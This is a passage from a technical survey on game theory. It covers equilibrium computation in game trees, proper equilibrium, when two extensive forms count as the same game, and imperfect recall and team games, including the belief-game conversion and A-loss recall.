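For a tree, the algorithm in *Structure theorems for game trees* attaches the bonus to a player's whole sequence of moves in a play, as in Govindan and Wilson's homeomorphism. One finds the starting equilibrium by working backwards from the endings, with each player choosing the action that leads to the largest bonus. The players must also give every sequence a small positive probability, because otherwise the path could fork, as it does in the three-ending tree. Blum and colleagues used a minimum of 0.0001 and noted that the results approach a perfect equilibrium as the minimum shrinks to zero.

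Computing the derivative matrix is usually the slowest part of each step. Its entry for two players' sequences is a sum over all the endings consistent with both, and the number of endings can grow exponentially with the number of players. Blum and colleagues avoid listing the endings when the game is given as a multi-agent influence diagram, a network of chance events, decisions and payoffs whose arrows show what each decision-maker knows and what each payoff depends on. They use standard methods for such networks to compute the necessary probabilities locally.

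In one test, landowners along a road first plan and then build a store or a house. Each gets a noisy report of one neighbour's plan, and payoffs depend only on what happens nearby. With nine landowners, the equivalent tree has about 67 million endings. The algorithm solved this game and chains of up to 21 players with three actions each, on a 3 GHz processor with 2 GB of memory. Its time per step grew roughly with the cube of the number of players. Govindan and Wilson's original tree algorithm outperformed Gambit, a standard software package, but neither could handle the larger games on that machine.

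The same approach found equilibria of normal-form games with up to 45 players and three actions each, provided that each player's payoff depended on only a few others. The errors were below 10⁻¹², while an earlier approximate method had average errors of up to 0.03. But the theory guarantees success only on the exact path, and a computer takes finite steps that can stray from it. In 29% of the normal-form games, the algorithm had to restart from new bonuses at least once. These results are about two decades old, so they are a poor guide to speed on current machines. There is still no useful general bound on the number of steps.

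Later methods smooth the path by adding a payoff term that keeps probabilities away from zero. Cao and Dang do this directly with behaviour strategies, so each player solves a small, well-behaved problem at every information set. Their method works for any number of players and needs neither the normal form nor the sequence form.

### Equilibria in which costly mistakes are rarer

Recent work has focused on refined equilibria, which also prescribe sensible moves after mistakes. In Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978), players occasionally make mistakes but make worse ones much less often. If one pure strategy has a lower expected payoff than another, its probability must be at most ε times the other's. A normal-form proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero.

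This condition can recover information that seems to be missing from the reduced normal form. In the running example, take the component in which player 1 opens with L and player 2 answers with l₁. If player 2 plans to play l with probability above 7/15, RL₁ is a smaller mistake for player 1 than RR₁. Player 2 should then expect L₁ after an unexpected R and answer with l almost always, which would make player 1 prefer R. If the probability is below 7/15, the same reasoning implies that player 2 should answer with r almost always, and player 1 again prefers R. Player 2 must therefore play l with probability exactly 7/15, and L₁ must follow a mistaken R with probability 5/18, as in the subgame perfect equilibrium.

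The definition compares all pairs of pure strategies, so applying it directly to a tree is hopeless. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, found a polynomial-time method for two-player zero-sum games, which solves a series of linear programs. The complexity for other trees remained open until Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, showed that finding a proper equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium:

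| Tree with perfect recall | Nash equilibrium | Normal-form proper equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Two players, general payoffs | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more players | FIXPₐ-complete | FIXPₐ-complete |

FIXPₐ is the class of problems that amount to approximating a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic. It applies to games with three or more players because their exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational.

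Von Stengel's tree with 20 opening moves illustrates the main idea. Player 1 makes 20 separate choices between left and right, so there are 20 possible single mistakes. Zhang and colleagues rank these mistakes by how much they lower player 1's payoff and give the least harmful one a small probability δ, the next δ², and so on. They then have to show that these 20 numbers come from a mixed strategy whose probabilities put all the pure strategies in the correct order, including those with several mistakes.

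The proof starts with a mixture of the best strategy and the strategies with one mistake each. An equal mixture of the best strategy and a strategy with two mistakes gives every mistake the same probability as an equal mixture of the two strategies that each make one of those mistakes. One can therefore move a little weight from the second mixture to the first without changing the probabilities of the 20 mistakes. Suitable choices of these weights put every strategy in the right order. The calculation only has to sort the 20 mistakes, although the proof refers to all 2²⁰ strategies.

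The result depends on the structure of trees. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard in general polytope games, even with two players, so a compact list of linear constraints is not enough by itself to make the computation efficient. They also note that checking whether given strategies form a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even for two-player normal-form games, although finding one is easier.

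Hou and colleagues independently found a related way to state the condition with sequences. They score each sequence by the highest payoff a player can get while using it. In their example, player 1 chooses C or E without knowing whether player 2 plays l or r. After C, player 1 learns player 2's move and chooses again. Suppose player 2 chooses between l and r by tossing a fair coin. E gives 0 or 6, for an average of 3. After C and l, player 1's best choice gives 4, but player 1 might mistakenly choose L₁, which gives 2. A player who makes this mistake can still get 5 after C and r, for an average of 3.5, so E is the worse mistake. Ranking the sequences by their own contributions to the expected payoff would reverse this order, because the sequence ending in L₁ contributes only 1.

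Their algorithms follow a smooth path to a proper equilibrium using this score. They tested two versions on random games with two or three players, with 20 games of each size. The better version solved every game of most sizes. It solved 19 of the 20 three-player games lasting up to seven moves, while the other version solved none of them within the time and step limits. In one family of games, the better version's median running time increased about 2,800-fold as the number of unknowns rose from 33 to 705. Exact methods for refined equilibria with several players are therefore still limited to trees much smaller than the poker games that researchers approach with CFR.

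*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for a different version of properness, which compares the actions at one information set while keeping the rest of the player's plan fixed, including later moves. To handle the division by zero that arises when a realization plan never reaches an information set, the algorithm first keeps every probability positive, then finds the exact limit of each sequence's probability divided by that of the sequence leading to it.

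## When are two trees the same game?

Myerson's proper equilibrium is defined on the payoff table, so it does not depend on which tree the table came from. Many trees can have the same table, and a solution concept that uses the tree, such as subgame perfect equilibrium, may give different answers for them. Game theorists disagree about whether this difference is a fault in the concept or in the table.

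### Four changes to a tree

In *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form* (1952), F. B. Thompson described four small changes to a tree that preserve its reduced normal form, meaning the normal form with only duplicate strategies merged. If two trees have the same reduced normal form, some sequence of these changes turns one into the other.

The first is interchanging moves. After R in the running example, player 2 picks l or r, and player 1 then picks L₁ or R₁ without seeing that choice. We can draw player 1's choice first and hide it from player 2. The endings, the payoffs and what each player knows stay the same.

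In the redrawn tree, player 1 chooses between L₁ and R₁ immediately after choosing R. Coalescing merges such successive moves into one, here a choice among L, RL₁ and RR₁. Player 2 then learns only whether player 1 chose L. Player 1 now has three pure strategies instead of four, so the full table of the new tree is the reduced table of the old one.

Adding a superfluous move is a more drastic change. In Govindan and Wilson's three-ending tree, player 2 chooses L or R only after seeing player 1 play B. Suppose player 2 must also choose after T, with the same payoffs either way, and can't see which move player 1 made, so that both of player 2's nodes form one information set. Player 2's choice still matters only after B, so player 2 can choose as if B had happened, and the table is unchanged. If B followed by L gives player 1 a payoff of 2, the equilibrium in which player 1 plays T because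 player 2 would answer B with R is not subgame perfect in the first tree. It is subgame perfect in the second, because the only subgame there is the whole game.

The fourth change, inflation–deflation, alters what players remember about their own moves. Inflation splits an information set if the player's own earlier choices distinguish its nodes, and deflation reverses the split. For the player who goes left or right, forgets which, and then goes left or right again, inflation divides the second information set in two, which restores the memory. This adds only instructions for situations that the player's first move rules out, so merging duplicate pure strategies leaves the same four as before.

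Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that inflation–deflation does not preserve a game's strategic features. For example, when the forgetful player faces an opponent who tries to guess the moves, randomising one move at a time guarantees the player only half as much as a mixed strategy does. After inflation, the two methods do equally well. The two trees have the same table, but they are the same game only for a player who can follow a plan made before play.

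Elmes and Reny also prove that trees with perfect recall don't need this change. Interchanging, coalescing and a modified way of adding superfluous moves are enough to connect any two such trees with the same reduced normal form, and every tree along the way has perfect recall. The modification matters because adding a superfluous move can otherwise break perfect recall. This would happen in the running example if player 1 also had to choose between L₁ and R₁ after L, in the same information set as after R.

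Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni find this approach more appealing in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (2019) because they regard memory as a trait of the player rather than part of the rules. They also report that Kohlberg and Mertens extended Thompson's result to games with chance moves by adding two more changes.

### Trees without payoffs

Battigalli and colleagues leave payoffs out of their comparison of trees, because a payoff table can treat two endings as one when they have the same payoffs. They group each player's realization-equivalent strategies and tabulate the ending that results from each combination of groups. Two trees are behaviourally equivalent if these tables match, up to relabelling.

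Their theorem covers finite trees with perfect recall and no chance moves. Two such trees are behaviourally equivalent exactly when one can be turned into the other by coalescing moves, interchanging them, and reversing these steps. Their version of interchanging also allows two players to move literally at the same time. Adding superfluous moves is not allowed, because it creates new endings. In the three-ending tree, for example, it would replace the ending T with two, T followed by L and T followed by R. This notion of sameness is therefore stricter than Thompson's, and it distinguishes a game in which player 2 observes player 1's move from one in which they move simultaneously.

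Every tree also has a unique simplest equivalent, which we can rebuild from the table of endings. At the root, we divide each player's strategies into the smallest groups that lead to separate sets of endings. In the running example, L, RL₁ and RR₁ lead to three separate sets, so player 1 moves first and has three actions. Player 2's strategy l₁l shares an ending with l₁r and another with r₁l, while l₁r and r₁l each share one with r₁r. All four strategies therefore form a single group, and player 2 does not move at the root. After player 1 chooses L, player 2's strategies divide by whether they include l₁ or r₁, so player 2 moves next. The result is the coalesced tree described above.

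Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, show that the table of endings has an unexpected limitation. In their example, player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and then player 1 can stop or continue again:

| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | Ending 1 | Ending 1 |
| Player 1 continues, then stops | Ending 2 | Ending 3 |
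| Player 1 continues twice | Ending 2 | Ending 4 |

No tree has this as its full table. Player 1 has three strategies and player 2 has two, so each could have only one information set. A tree with four endings would then have just one decision node for each player. If player 1 moved first, two of player 1's three actions would end the game immediately, but only the first row has the same ending throughout. If player 2 moved first, one of player 2's actions would end the game immediately, but neither column has the same ending throughout.

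Battigalli and colleagues' procedure recovers the original three-move tree from this table, so Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger seem to overstate when they conclude that reconstructing a tree takes information about how the table was reduced. The example does show that one cannot read the rows as the actions in some tree, and that merging duplicates can produce a table that looks like a game in its own right but is only a summary of one.

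### Splitting a three-way choice

Coalescing seems harmless, and both notions of equivalence allow it, but it can change which equilibria count as reasonable. Hillas and Kohlberg, in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), give an example with the following reduced table:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| M | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the first tree, player 1 chooses among T, M and B in one step. T ends the game. After M or B, player 2 chooses L or R, knowing only that player 1 did not choose T.

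Suppose player 1 plays T and player 2 plans L. Player 1 gets 3 and would get 2 or 1 by switching. Player 2's plan is optimal if, after an unexpected move, player 2 believes B is at least as likely as M. The plans form a sequential equilibrium because this tree does not restrict what player 2 may believe after such a move. They are also subgame perfect because the tree has no smaller subgame.

In the second tree, player 1 first chooses between T and In, and after In chooses between M and B. Player 2's position is the same as before. But In now starts a subgame, in which player 1 does better with M than with B whatever player 2 does. Player 2 must therefore expect M and answer with R, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4. This is more than the 3 from T, so player 1 chooses In. No subgame perfect equilibrium of this tree, and therefore no sequential equilibrium, has player 1 choosing T.

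Battigalli and colleagues describe how several solution concepts respond to such changes:

| Solution concept | Changes that do not affect it |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, iterated dominance, strategic stability | All that preserve the reduced normal form |
| Several versions of extensive-form rationalizability | Interchanging and coalescing |
| Subgame perfect equilibrium, Selten's perfect equilibrium | Interchanging only |
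| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Not even interchanging |

Extensive-form rationalizability selects the plans that a player could justify, at every information set the plan can reach, by some belief about the other players. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires moves to be optimal given the players' beliefs, but places almost no limits on those beliefs after unexpected moves.

### Is the order of moves strategic information?

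Kohlberg and Mertens list invariance, backward induction and iterated dominance as three conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing. On their view, equivalent trees represent the same decision problem, and rational players' choices should not depend on which tree is used.

Hillas and Kohlberg defend this position without denying that games unfold over time. They argue that someone who had to fix a plan in advance could consider everything that would matter during play, and that each consideration would affect that person's incentives in the same way as it would during play. In the example, player 1 can see that M is better than B before deciding whether to choose T, and player 2 can see this too, so an extra node gives neither of them new information.

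Selten and others reply that the table loses information. Whether that information matters depends largely on how one explains a move that should not have happened. In the first tree, if player 1 meant to choose T and slipped, B is as likely as M, so player 2's answer of L makes sense. In the second tree, reaching B would take two slips, one to In and one to B, so player 2 has good reason to expect M. Someone who thinks of mistakes as slips can therefore treat the two trees differently without being inconsistent. But if an unexpected move is more likely to be a deliberate choice based on a different view of the game, player 2 should expect M in both trees, because no view of player 2's behaviour makes B the better choice.

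Battigalli and colleagues reject invariance as a requirement of rationality. They treat it as an interesting property that a solution concept may or may not have, and think the solution concept needs a separate justification. They also note that players themselves may not regard equivalent trees as equivalent. If two people choose in turn and neither sees the other's choice, only the first to choose can worry about being spied on. A defender of invariance can answer that the possibility of spying belongs in the tree, and that the two trees would then no longer be equivalent. This answer works only if the model includes everything the players care about. In *Transformations of Games*, Perea likewise makes the desirability of invariance depend on whether one believes that a given change affects the game's strategic features.

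Real players respond to how a game is presented. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Battigalli (2024), in *Cognitive Hierarchies and the Strategy Method*, notes that experimental subjects behave differently when they play it move by move than when they choose in advance where to stop. He studies a model in which players differ in how many steps of reasoning they use, and shows that its predictions depend only on the full normal form but can change when duplicate strategies are merged. Merging matters because it changes how often a player who picks at random chooses each strategy. Such a player chooses T one time in three in Hillas and Kohlberg's first tree, but half the time in the second. This evidence counts against using invariance to predict behaviour, but it doesn't establish how rational players should choose.

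### Recovering the tree's reasoning from the table

Several results show that the table keeps much of the information needed for backward induction. If the table lost that information, defenders of invariance would have to give up one of their own conditions.

Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels showed in 1993 that ties in the reduced normal form reflect structures in the tree, such as information sets and subgames. In Hillas and Kohlberg's table, the two cells in row T are the same, so player 2's choice matters only if player 1 plays M or B. Player 2 can therefore choose as if T were ruled out, even when both players move at once. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger object that some ties occur only because different endings happen to have the same payoffs. We cannot distinguish these from ties that come from the tree by looking at the table alone.

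Proper equilibrium gives a more general way to recover backward induction. Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a normal form induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan is optimal at each of their information sets when the other players occasionally make mistakes and the player ignores their own possible future mistakes. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also sequential. Kohlberg and Mertens proved a result similar to van Damme's for sequential equilibrium.

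In the three-row table above, B always earns player 1 less than M, so in a proper equilibrium B must be a much rarer mistake than M. Player 2 then answers an unexpected move with R, so player 1 prefers M to T. Properness therefore rules out T without anyone having to split the choice.

In this example, iterated dominance would have been enough, since we could delete B and then L. Hillas and Kohlberg give a game in which it is not. Player 1 can take a payoff of 5 or enter a subgame whose three equilibria give player 1 payoffs of 8, 7 and 6. Player 1 should enter, but no strategy in the table is dominated, and staying out is a Nash equilibrium outcome. By van Damme's theorem, every proper equilibrium is subgame perfect in this tree, so player 1 enters in every proper equilibrium.

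Hillas and Kohlberg conjectured the converse of the theorem, that an equilibrium which is quasi-perfect in every tree with a given normal form must be proper, but they later found a counterexample. The converse does hold if the same sequence of small mistakes must support the equilibrium in all of those trees.

### Why a solution has to be a set

Van Damme's theorem applies to trees with the same normal form. If equivalent trees may also differ by redundant strategies that copy mixtures of other strategies, one equilibrium may not be enough. *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2006) shows this with a game in which two players alternate. Player 1 can stop with payoffs (1, 0), then player 2 with (0, 2), then player 1 with (3, 0), and then player 2 with (0, 4). If nobody stops, both get 0. By backward induction, both players stop at their first opportunity.

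Now suppose that player 1, after declining to stop, can either continue as before or use a lottery. With probability 1 − δ, the lottery ends the game with payoffs (1, 0). With probability δ, the game continues, and the lottery then stops it at player 1's next turn with probability 1/4 and never stops it with probability 3/4. Player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 used the lottery. The lottery is equivalent to a mixture of strategies that player 1 already had, so it disappears from the reduced normal form when we delete such mixtures as well as duplicate strategies.

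Player 2 can no longer plan to stop for certain. If player 2 did, the lottery would be better for player 1 than continuing. Player 2 would then attribute an unexpected continuation to the lottery, and would earn an average of 3 by continuing, compared with 2 by stopping. The new tree has a unique sequential equilibrium, in which player 1 still stops at once but player 2 plans to stop with probability

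(8 + δ) / (12 − 3δ).

For δ = 1/2, this probability is 17/21. It rises from 2/3 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so player 2's equilibrium plan differs across the equivalent trees. A solution that contains a sequential equilibrium for each tree must include the whole range of these probabilities. The outcome is the same in every tree because player 1 always stops immediately.

Govindan and Wilson prove a general result of this kind for finite games with perfect recall. They assume that a solution depends only on the reduced normal form, and that every pattern of small mistakes leads to some quasi-perfect equilibrium in the solution. Any set of equilibria that meets both conditions is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, which means that whatever small mistakes the players have to make, the resulting game has an equilibrium close to the set. The theorem thus derives robustness from two principles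 about reasoning, although the second is already close to the conclusion because it covers every pattern of mistakes.

### The 2025 axioms

In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, Govindan and Wilson replace that assumption with a requirement for only one quasi-perfect equilibrium, and strengthen the invariance conditions instead. A solution is a closed, connected set of Nash equilibria, and every game must have at least one. They impose three axioms:

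- For every tree with perfect recall, each solution of its normal form contains a strategy combination equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree.
- Adding inferior strategies that are strategically irrelevant does not change the solutions.
- Adding players whose choices are strategically irrelevant to the original players does not change the solutions for the original players.

The additions count as "irrelevant" only if they create no new equilibria among the original strategies. Each belief that players could hold in the larger game, at least near its equilibria, must also correspond to a belief in the original game that gives the same ranking of their actions.

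The theorem applies to trees with perfect recall, generic payoffs and any finite number of players. Every solution must contain a set that is stable in Mertens's later and more demanding sense, so the outcome it selects must be stable. Mertens's stable sets satisfy all three axioms, so the axioms are consistent. The axioms do not always select a single outcome, because a game can have several stable outcomes.

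The beer–quiche game shows how the axioms work together. The quiche outcome depends on the receiver's belief that a beer drinker is probably weak. Govindan and Wilson add two outsiders who play a game of their own. The first outsider normally takes a safe option but could choose Middle, which forces the strong type to order beer, or Bottom, which forces the weak type to order it. Govindan and Wilson also give the weak type an inferior strategy with the same effect as Bottom.

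The first outsider takes the safe option only if the second is indifferent between two replies, which requires the second to believe Middle is twice as likely as Bottom. The weak type's deviations count as Bottom, so they cannot be too frequent compared with Middle. A receiver who sees beer must therefore think the sender is more likely to be strong, and won't fight. The strong type then prefers beer, so no sequential equilibrium of the enlarged game has the quiche outcome.

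If the conditions for irrelevance no longer require beliefs in the two games to correspond, the axioms apply to more additions and select components with non-zero degree instead of stable sets. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability because a component with non-zero degree can include dominated strategies. But they admit that checking stability in an application is a "forbidding task", and suggest simpler tests that often give the same answer.

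These theorems show that invariance and backward induction are compatible. They are less effective against Selten's objection, because they assume invariance without justifying it. Someone who thinks that player 2 may reasonably treat M and B as equally likely slips in the three-way tree can reject the axioms along with their conclusion.

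## What happens when a player forgets?

Without perfect recall, the sequence form's linear equations may no longer describe what a player can do. Forgetting can also leave a game with no equilibrium in behaviour strategies, and can make finding a good strategy intractable even when there is no opponent.

### A shoot-out with no equilibrium

Wichardt showed in 2008 that a game with imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a penalty shoot-out, a variation of his game. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot succeeds only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper, who sees neither, dives the other way. If a goal is worth 1 and anything else 0, this is the earlier game in which an opponent guesses a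 forgetful player's moves.

Suppose the goalkeeper favours one side. The shooter's best reply is to choose the other side both times, but then the goalkeeper should dive to that side. Suppose instead that the goalkeeper dives each way half the time. The shooter can then score half the time, but only if the two choices always agree. Because the choices are independent, they always agree only if the shooter is certain to pick the same side both times, and then the goalkeeper should dive to that side. So no pair of behaviour strategies is an equilibrium.

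The shooter can guarantee only 1/4 with independent choices, while the goalkeeper cannot hold the shooter below 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues show that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when these two numbers are equal, and that if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, the two numbers differ by at most 2ε. Here they differ by 1/4, so whatever the players do, one of them can gain at least 1/8 by deviating.

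Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the approximate version of this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?". Computer scientists believe this class is harder than NP. The proof combines the shoot-out with a second game, so that the players can avoid the shoot-out in equilibrium only if a hard question about the second game has a particular answer.

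Mixed strategies restore the equilibrium, but Tewolde and colleagues set them aside because they require the player to remember its random draw. How convincing this is depends on why the player forgets. One of their examples is a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about that person. That rule would still let the assistant store a random number and so use a mixed strategy, whereas an agent that loses all its memory between moves could not use one.

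### Why one forgetful player is hard to advise

Koller and Megiddo's 1992 hardness result holds even for games with only one player. Carminati and colleagues give a short proof, based on one by Chu and Halpern, that turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause names three variables, as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". No known method solves every such puzzle quickly.

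In the game, chance picks a clause and then one of its three variables. The player sees the variable but not the clause, and sets the variable to true or false. The player then forgets both the variable and its value, sees the clause, and names one of the variables in it. The player wins if this is the variable that chance picked and its value satisfies the clause.

A pure strategy for the first move assigns a value to each variable, so it is a candidate solution to the puzzle. At the second move, the player has a one-in-three chance of naming the right variable, and does best to name one whose value satisfies the clause. The probability of winning is therefore one third of the share of clauses that the candidate satisfies. The best probability is 1/3 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If the list consists of the eight possible clauses about a, b and c, for example, every candidate violates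 exactly one, so the best probability is 7/24.

With m clauses, the tree has only 18m endings, so a fast method for all such games would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The difficulty comes entirely from forgetting. A player who remembered the variable would name it, and could then set each variable separately to whichever value satisfies more of the clauses that contain it. Even approximating the best probability to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard.

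### A team is a forgetful player

Suppose two bridge partners want the same result but hold different cards. A single player choosing for both would know the first partner's hand when choosing that partner's card, but would have to act as if they had forgotten it when choosing the second partner's. Carminati and colleagues therefore turn a team into one player with imperfect recall by giving that player all the members' information sets. Conversely, you can turn a forgetful player into a team by assigning each information set to a different person with the same goal. The hardness proof above could equally describe two teammates, one who sees the variable and one who sees the clause.

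A behaviour strategy also corresponds to members who randomise independently, and a mixed strategy to members who draw a joint plan at random before play and then each follow their own part. Foo and Schipper's objection that a forgetful player could not carry out a mixed strategy has less force here, because each member has to remember only their own part.

Carminati and colleagues use a signalling game to show how much the joint draw can matter. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to the first member of a team, who publicly announces 0 or 1. The second member and an opponent then each guess the bit. The team wins 1 if the second member guesses right and the opponent guesses wrong, and otherwise loses 1.

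If the members randomise independently, the team's value is −1/2. Let q be the probability that the bit is 1 after a given announcement, and r the probability that the second member guesses 1. The team wins with probability qr if the opponent guesses 0, and with probability (1 − q)(1 − r) if the opponent guesses 1. The smaller of these is at most 1/4, which is also the limit in the shoot-out. The team can reach 1/4 by making a meaningless announcement and guessing at random.

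If the team can flip a coin that only its members see, the value rises to 0. On heads, the first member announces the true bit and the second repeats it. On tails, the first announces the wrong bit and the second reverses it. The second member is always right, while the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and is wrong half the time.

### The belief game

Carminati and colleagues convert such a game into one with perfect recall, which they call the belief game. They replace the team with a coordinator who knows less than the members do but never forgets anything. The method assumes that players always know how many moves have taken place, so it excludes absent-mindedness.

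1. **Form a belief.** We link two nodes at the same depth if they are in the same information set of the team, or if they lead to nodes that are. A belief is a set of nodes that such links connect. The nodes for bit 0 and bit 1 are linked because the second member may later be unable to tell which bit chance picked. The coordinator's first belief contains both nodes, although the first member knows the bit.
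2. **Choose a prescription.** A prescription names an action for every information set that overlaps the belief. Here there are four: tell the truth, lie, always announce 0, and always announce 1.
3. **List the nodes that can follow.** If the prescription is to tell the truth, these are "bit 0, announced 0" and "bit 1, announced 1".
4. **Split the list.** We divide these nodes into connected groups, and the coordinator learns which group contains the current node. The two nodes in step 3 are not linked, so the coordinator learns the bit. Under "always announce 0", both possible nodes are in the same information set, so they stay together and the coordinator learns nothing.
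5. **Repeat.** The coordinator prescribes the second member's guess, and continues in this way until the game ends.

The belief game has perfect recall because each of the coordinator's information sets records the whole sequence of past beliefs and prescriptions. This gives the team no illegitimate help, because every member knows the joint plan and the coordinator learns nothing that a member will later need to be told.

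Kuhn's theorem now applies, so the coordinator can randomise one prescription at a time. In the signalling game, the coordinator replaces the team's secret coin with a random choice at a single information set, prescribing "tell the truth" or "lie" with probability 1/2 each, and then prescribes the correct guess. The opponent hears the announcement but not the prescription.

The conversion also keeps the team's strategies. Together, the two members have four information sets with two actions each, which gives 16 joint plans, or 12 after merging duplicates. The coordinator has four plans that begin with telling the truth, because it prescribes one of two guesses after each of the two announcements. It has four more that begin with lying and two for each constant announcement, which also makes 12.

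Any joint plan determines what the coordinator prescribes at each belief. Conversely, a coordinator's plan gives a joint plan if it prescribes only one action for each of the team's information sets. It could prescribe two only if it could lead to two different beliefs that overlap the same information set. This can't happen, because such beliefs would have had to separate at an earlier split, and a split separates only nodes whose descendants never share an information set. Corresponding plans lead to the same endings, so they have the same payoffs.

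### How large the converted game becomes

The belief game often repeats positions. For example, the team can reach "bit 0, announced 0, guessed 0" by telling the truth or by always announcing 0. The possible continuations from a belief depend only on that belief, so Carminati and colleagues merge these copies into a directed graph, in which separate paths can meet again. Its constraints are still linear and require the probability flowing into a belief from all its predecessors to equal the probability flowing out through the prescriptions. One can build the graph directly from the original tree.

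The size depends on a number k, which measures how much a player can forget. For each group of linked nodes in the tree, we count the information sets the player has passed through to reach it, including the current ones but leaving out any that a later information set lets the player remember. The largest such count is k. In the signalling game, k is 3 because, when the second member guesses, the count includes the first member's two information sets and the current one. In Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, so k is at most 2,652.

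If the tree has N nodes, depth d and at most b actions at each node, the belief game has at most b to the power d(2k + 1) nodes. In some games it has at least b to the power 2k(d − 4). The graph for each side has at most N(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹ edges, so the depth no longer appears in the exponent. With b = 2, d = 10 and k = 6, the belief game has at most 2¹³⁰ nodes, while each side's graph has at most 2,187 edges for every node of the original tree.

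Carminati and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture, no method can confine the exponential growth to a factor that depends on k alone. But if players remember their own actions and when they took them, one can split each large choice into a series of two-way choices. This reduces the base from b + 1 to 3 and makes the tree slightly larger.

The way beliefs split affects the size of the graph. Earlier methods grouped nodes by their links in the full tree, even when those links depended on nodes that the prescriptions so far had ruled out. In one constructed example, ignoring those nodes reduces the graph from 30 million edges to about 1,000.

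Carminati and colleagues ran a version of counterfactual regret minimisation on the graph and compared it with column generation, which starts with a few joint plans and repeatedly adds a best reply found with an integer program. The times below are for an accuracy of 0.0001 and include building the graph. In each game, two players form a team against the third.

| Game | Nodes | k | Nodes in belief game | Edges in team's graph | Time with graph | Time with column generation |
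|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 618 million | 15.6 million | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | Not built | Not built | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | Not built | 13.7 million | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 1.8 billion | 3.5 million | 21 s | 28 min |
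| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 178 million | 4.2 million | 43 s | Over 6 h |

For the graph, the amount of private information matters more than the size of the tree. The graph handles the largest tree easily because k is only 4, but fails on a tree one fortieth of that size with k = 24. Column generation instead struggles when there are many information sets, because its joint plans multiply with their number.

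In theory, the difficulty also depends on the opponent and on whether team members can randomise together. Carminati and colleagues classify the problem of deciding whether a team can guarantee a given payoff:

| | Against one player with perfect recall | Against another team |
|---|---|---|
| Shared randomness | NP-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Independent randomness | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

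Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with instant answers to NP questions. If these classes differ, sharing randomness makes the two-team problem easier, because it no longer matters which team commits to its strategy first. With independent randomness, one must find a strategy for one team that does well against every strategy of the other.

### Forgetting only one's own actions

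Forgetting is easier to handle when a player has A-loss recall, which means that every loss of memory comes from forgetting an action of their own. More exactly, for any two nodes in one information set, the player's past actions are either the same or first differ at an information set where the player chose differently. The player who goes left or right and then forgets which way they went has A-loss recall. A player does not have it if they see a coin toss, make a choice that depends on it, and then forget the toss.

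A mixed strategy compensates for A-loss recall, because the plan drawn before play specifies the player's action at each information set. Carminati and colleagues note that a game has A-loss recall exactly when inflation, one of Thompson's four changes to a tree, turns it into a game with perfect recall. After inflation, the sequence form describes the player's mixed strategies.

The repair requires one random draw shared across the player's decisions, which a behaviour strategy does not allow. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) report that finding the best behaviour strategy for a player with A-loss recall who commits first is NP-hard, even if the opponent has perfect recall. If the player with perfect recall commits first instead, the problem takes polynomial time. The forgetful player does not need to randomise, because some pure strategy is always a best reply.

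Gimbert and colleagues give a method that can turn a game into one with A-loss recall by reordering its moves. In their smallest example, Alice and Bob roll a die with outcomes 0, 1 and 2 and then each choose heads or tails. They win if their choices match after a 0 or a 2, or differ after a 1. Alice moves first, knowing only whether the roll was a 2. Bob sees neither the die nor Alice's choice.

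If we treat the team as one player, that player learns something about the die before Alice's move and forgets it before Bob's, so the game does not have A-loss recall. But Bob knows nothing when he chooses, so he can choose before the roll instead. In the new tree, Bob moves first, then chance, and then Alice, who still does not see Bob's choice. The player now forgets only their own action, which A-loss recall allows. Each ending involves the same actions as before, so its probability under any given strategy is unchanged.

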